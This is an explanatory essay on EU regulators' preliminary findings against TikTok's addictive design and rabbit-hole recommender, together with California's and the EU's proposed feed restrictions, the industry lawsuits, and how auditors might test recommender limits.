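The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024. According to BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors* (2024), it was investigating whether TikTok's design encourages addiction and leads users into "rabbit holes", among other things. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* describes how, that October, the Commission asked TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat which parameters their recommenders use.

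On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA. The finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the Commission, these features constantly reward people with new videos, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain on "autopilot" (IT-Online, *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm*, 2026), much as moreish content hooks the impulsive self in the model of the two selves.

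The Commission also thinks that TikTok's risk assessment left out important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It considers the existing safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wants TikTok to gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

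TikTok told Computer Weekly that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every means available.

### TikTok and the rabbit hole

A second preliminary finding, on 6 November 2026, focuses on the recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission believes repeated exposure can harm mental health, particularly in minors and vulnerable adults.

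A user who notices the loop may not be able to stop it. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to an explicit request to see less of something. Suppose that an app scores dieting videos at 0.5 for Lena. It adds 0.05 whenever she watches one to the end, and subtracts 0.2 when she taps "not interested". One tap lowers the score to 0.3, but four more videos watched to the end bring it back to 0.5. (These numbers are invented, and TikTok's algorithm is far more complicated.)

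The investigators' tests seem to have found something similar. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, because the alleged harm comes from accumulated exposure. They keep their exact methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

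The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The Kuaishou data supports dropping viewing time, which was a poor indicator there of what people didn't want. But few people use such controls, and without viewing time a feed would have much less data on everyone else. It might then rely more on likes, which are also a form of engagement.

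TikTok denies this finding too. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, the company called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

Neither finding was final in early November 2026, and the Commission hadn't fined TikTok under the DSA. TikTok can examine the evidence, reply and propose changes. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that level, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. He also quotes a researcher who expects the process to be slow, because appeals in earlier cases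 have taken a year or more.

### Bans on personalised feeds

California's Assembly Bill 1709, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, bars platforms from giving under-16s an "addictive feed", without requiring proof that a particular feed is harmful. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* summarises the definition as any feed that uses information about the user or their device to recommend, select or prioritise users' posts. This appears to cover a personalised feed of maths lessons as well as one of dieting videos. The law also bans autoplay for this age group.

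An older California law, Senate Bill 976, restricts such feeds for minors unless their parents consent. The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act in September 2026. According to Martin, it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, an idea officials took directly from the TikTok investigation. In August 2026, Meta also agreed to change the feeds on Facebook and Instagram to settle a case brought by most US states over harm to young users.

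| Measure | What happens to the feed | Can a parent decide? | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Bill 1709 | No personalised feed for under-16s | No | Due on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it |
| Senate Bill 976 | No "addictive feed" for minors by default | Yes, by consenting to it | Due on 1 January 2027, with an appeal pending |
| EU KIDS Act | No recommendations to children that rely solely on engagement | Parents would manage the accounts of 13- and 14-year-olds | Proposal before the European Parliament and the Council |
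| Meta's settlement | Teenagers can choose a non-algorithmic feed | Yes, by making that feed the default | Agreed in August 2026 |

A ban on personalisation would break the loop the Commission describes. If an app doesn't use Lena's viewing history, it can't respond to her watching one dieting video by showing her more. But it can still show her many of them if they are popular overall. A ban could even increase exposure for users who had been avoiding such videos, as TipTop's random feed did with toxic posts.

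Some protective limits also need personal information. To limit Lena to ten dieting videos a day, the app has to record how many she has watched, and to apply her parents' rules, it has to know whose child she is. A law that restricts the use of personal information to prevent harm could also forbid these safeguards unless it exempts them.

The KIDS Act would allow more flexibility, but the word "solely" could become a loophole. A platform might add a survey question with a tiny weight and claim that it no longer relies on engagement alone. Other parts of the proposal would be harder to evade. National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes a ban on under-13s having their own social media accounts, and time limits for 13- and 14-year-olds.

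Some countries restrict who can use social media instead of regulating what feeds show. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from social media, and LaCasse says in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the UK has introduced a ban for the same age group. An age limit doesn't require anyone to define a harmful feed, but it doesn't restrict what feeds show to users aged 16 and over.

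### Is a feed protected speech?

Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits against Assembly Bill 1709 on 4 November 2026. They argue that choosing and ordering posts is editorial judgement, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In its complaint, Meta accuses California of trying to become "the editor, curator and controller of online speech" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children*, 2026). The companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

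Ortutay reports in *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* that TikTok compares its feed to the way bookshops, television networks and streaming services select what to offer. The comparison with bookshops is weak, because a shop shows every customer the same shelves and doesn't rearrange them according to how long each person looks at a cover. Streaming services are a better comparison, since many of them personalise what they offer.

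US courts usually judge laws aimed at particular messages more strictly than laws that apply regardless of the message. California's broad definition may therefore help its law in court, because it doesn't single out any topic, but it also makes the law restrict many harmless recommendations. A law against showing teenagers long runs of dieting videos would target the harm much more precisely, but it would look more like censorship. The Commission faces a milder version of this problem, and its officials stressed that the TikTok case wasn't about removing content.

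TikTok also objects that the law ignores parents. Its lawyers describe a mother who limits her 15-year-old daughter to 30 minutes a day and is happy for a personalised feed to introduce the girl to musicians and science teachers. Under Assembly Bill 1709, the mother can't allow this. The objection has some merit, but it doesn't apply to Senate Bill 976, which lets her choose. The usual argument for a strict default is that many parents never use parental controls. This is consistent with the Commission's complaint that TikTok's controls take time and skill to set up.

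Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also objected to the bill, which it thought so broad that it amounted to banning teenagers from social media altogether. The law also requires platforms to verify ages, so they may have to collect more data about everyone. The DSA's Article 28 avoids this by not obliging platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, however, supports the California law and says courts have already been rejecting the industry's First Amendment claims.

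No court had ruled on the new lawsuits by 6 November. A federal appeals court will probably hear arguments about Senate Bill 976 in spring 2027, and its decision may affect both laws.

### What an auditor could measure

The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion on a platform's compliance can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A platform may decline to follow the auditor's recommendations, but must justify this in writing and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

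Some duties are easy to test. To check compliance with Article 38, an auditor could set up two accounts in the same town, use one to watch dieting videos and the other to watch football, then switch both to the version without profiling. The two feeds should differ no more than those of two brand-new accounts. The same test would work for California's ban.

The duty to reduce risk is much harder to test, because "effective" has no number attached. Before an auditor could check for rabbit holes, somebody would have to make several decisions, for example:

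| Decision | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What to count | Dieting videos watched in a day |
| Whose feeds to check | Users under 18 |
| How many are too many | More than 20 |
| How many users may exceed this | Fewer than 1% |

The auditor could then check a random sample of users' records. If exactly 1% of users exceeded the limit, a sample of 299 would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. A sample of that size with no breaches is therefore fairly strong evidence that the platform complies. However, on a platform with 10 million users under 18, a 1% allowance would still let nearly 100,000 of them exceed the limit every day.

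A second test could check whether the "not interested" button works. The auditor could play dieting videos on several hundred accounts for a week, tap the button on half the accounts, and compare how many dieting videos each half gets over the next month. The auditor wouldn't need the exact algorithm for this, just as the Commission's investigators didn't need it for their tests.

Both tests depend on recognising dieting videos, and automatic labels are often wrong. A platform and its auditor could therefore disagree about whether the same feed breaches the limit. They would do better to agree on a set of labelled examples in advance.

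Choosing the numbers in the table also requires a judgement that cannot come from testing. A limit of 5 videos would reduce exposure more than a limit of 20, but it would also get in the way of more teenagers who are looking for recipes or training for a sport. Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate as well as effective, so somebody has to weigh the reduced exposure against that interference. The limit they choose can then be a hard constraint like any other.

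If each platform chooses its own limit, it can choose one it already meets, as Avito did by defining its limits relative to its current ranking. Regulators could instead set common limits, starting from the reports that the European Board for Digital Services (2026) publishes with the Commission on the most common risks and measures to reduce them. Regulators could publish the limits while keeping the test accounts secret.

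A platform may meet its limit without making anyone healthier, because the limit restricts the number of videos and doesn't measure well-being, which the law is meant to protect. To find out whether a safeguard helps, a platform has to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. TikTok appears to have had such a comparison. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, according to which TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

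His death shows why a control group is hard to defend once a company believes that its safeguard works, though only the figures for the whole group could help to establish whether the changes would have protected him. A less troubling method is to give each new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and to everyone else a few weeks later. An auditor could compare the two groups in the meantime, but a few weeks may be too short to detect an effect on something that changes as slowly as an eating disorder.
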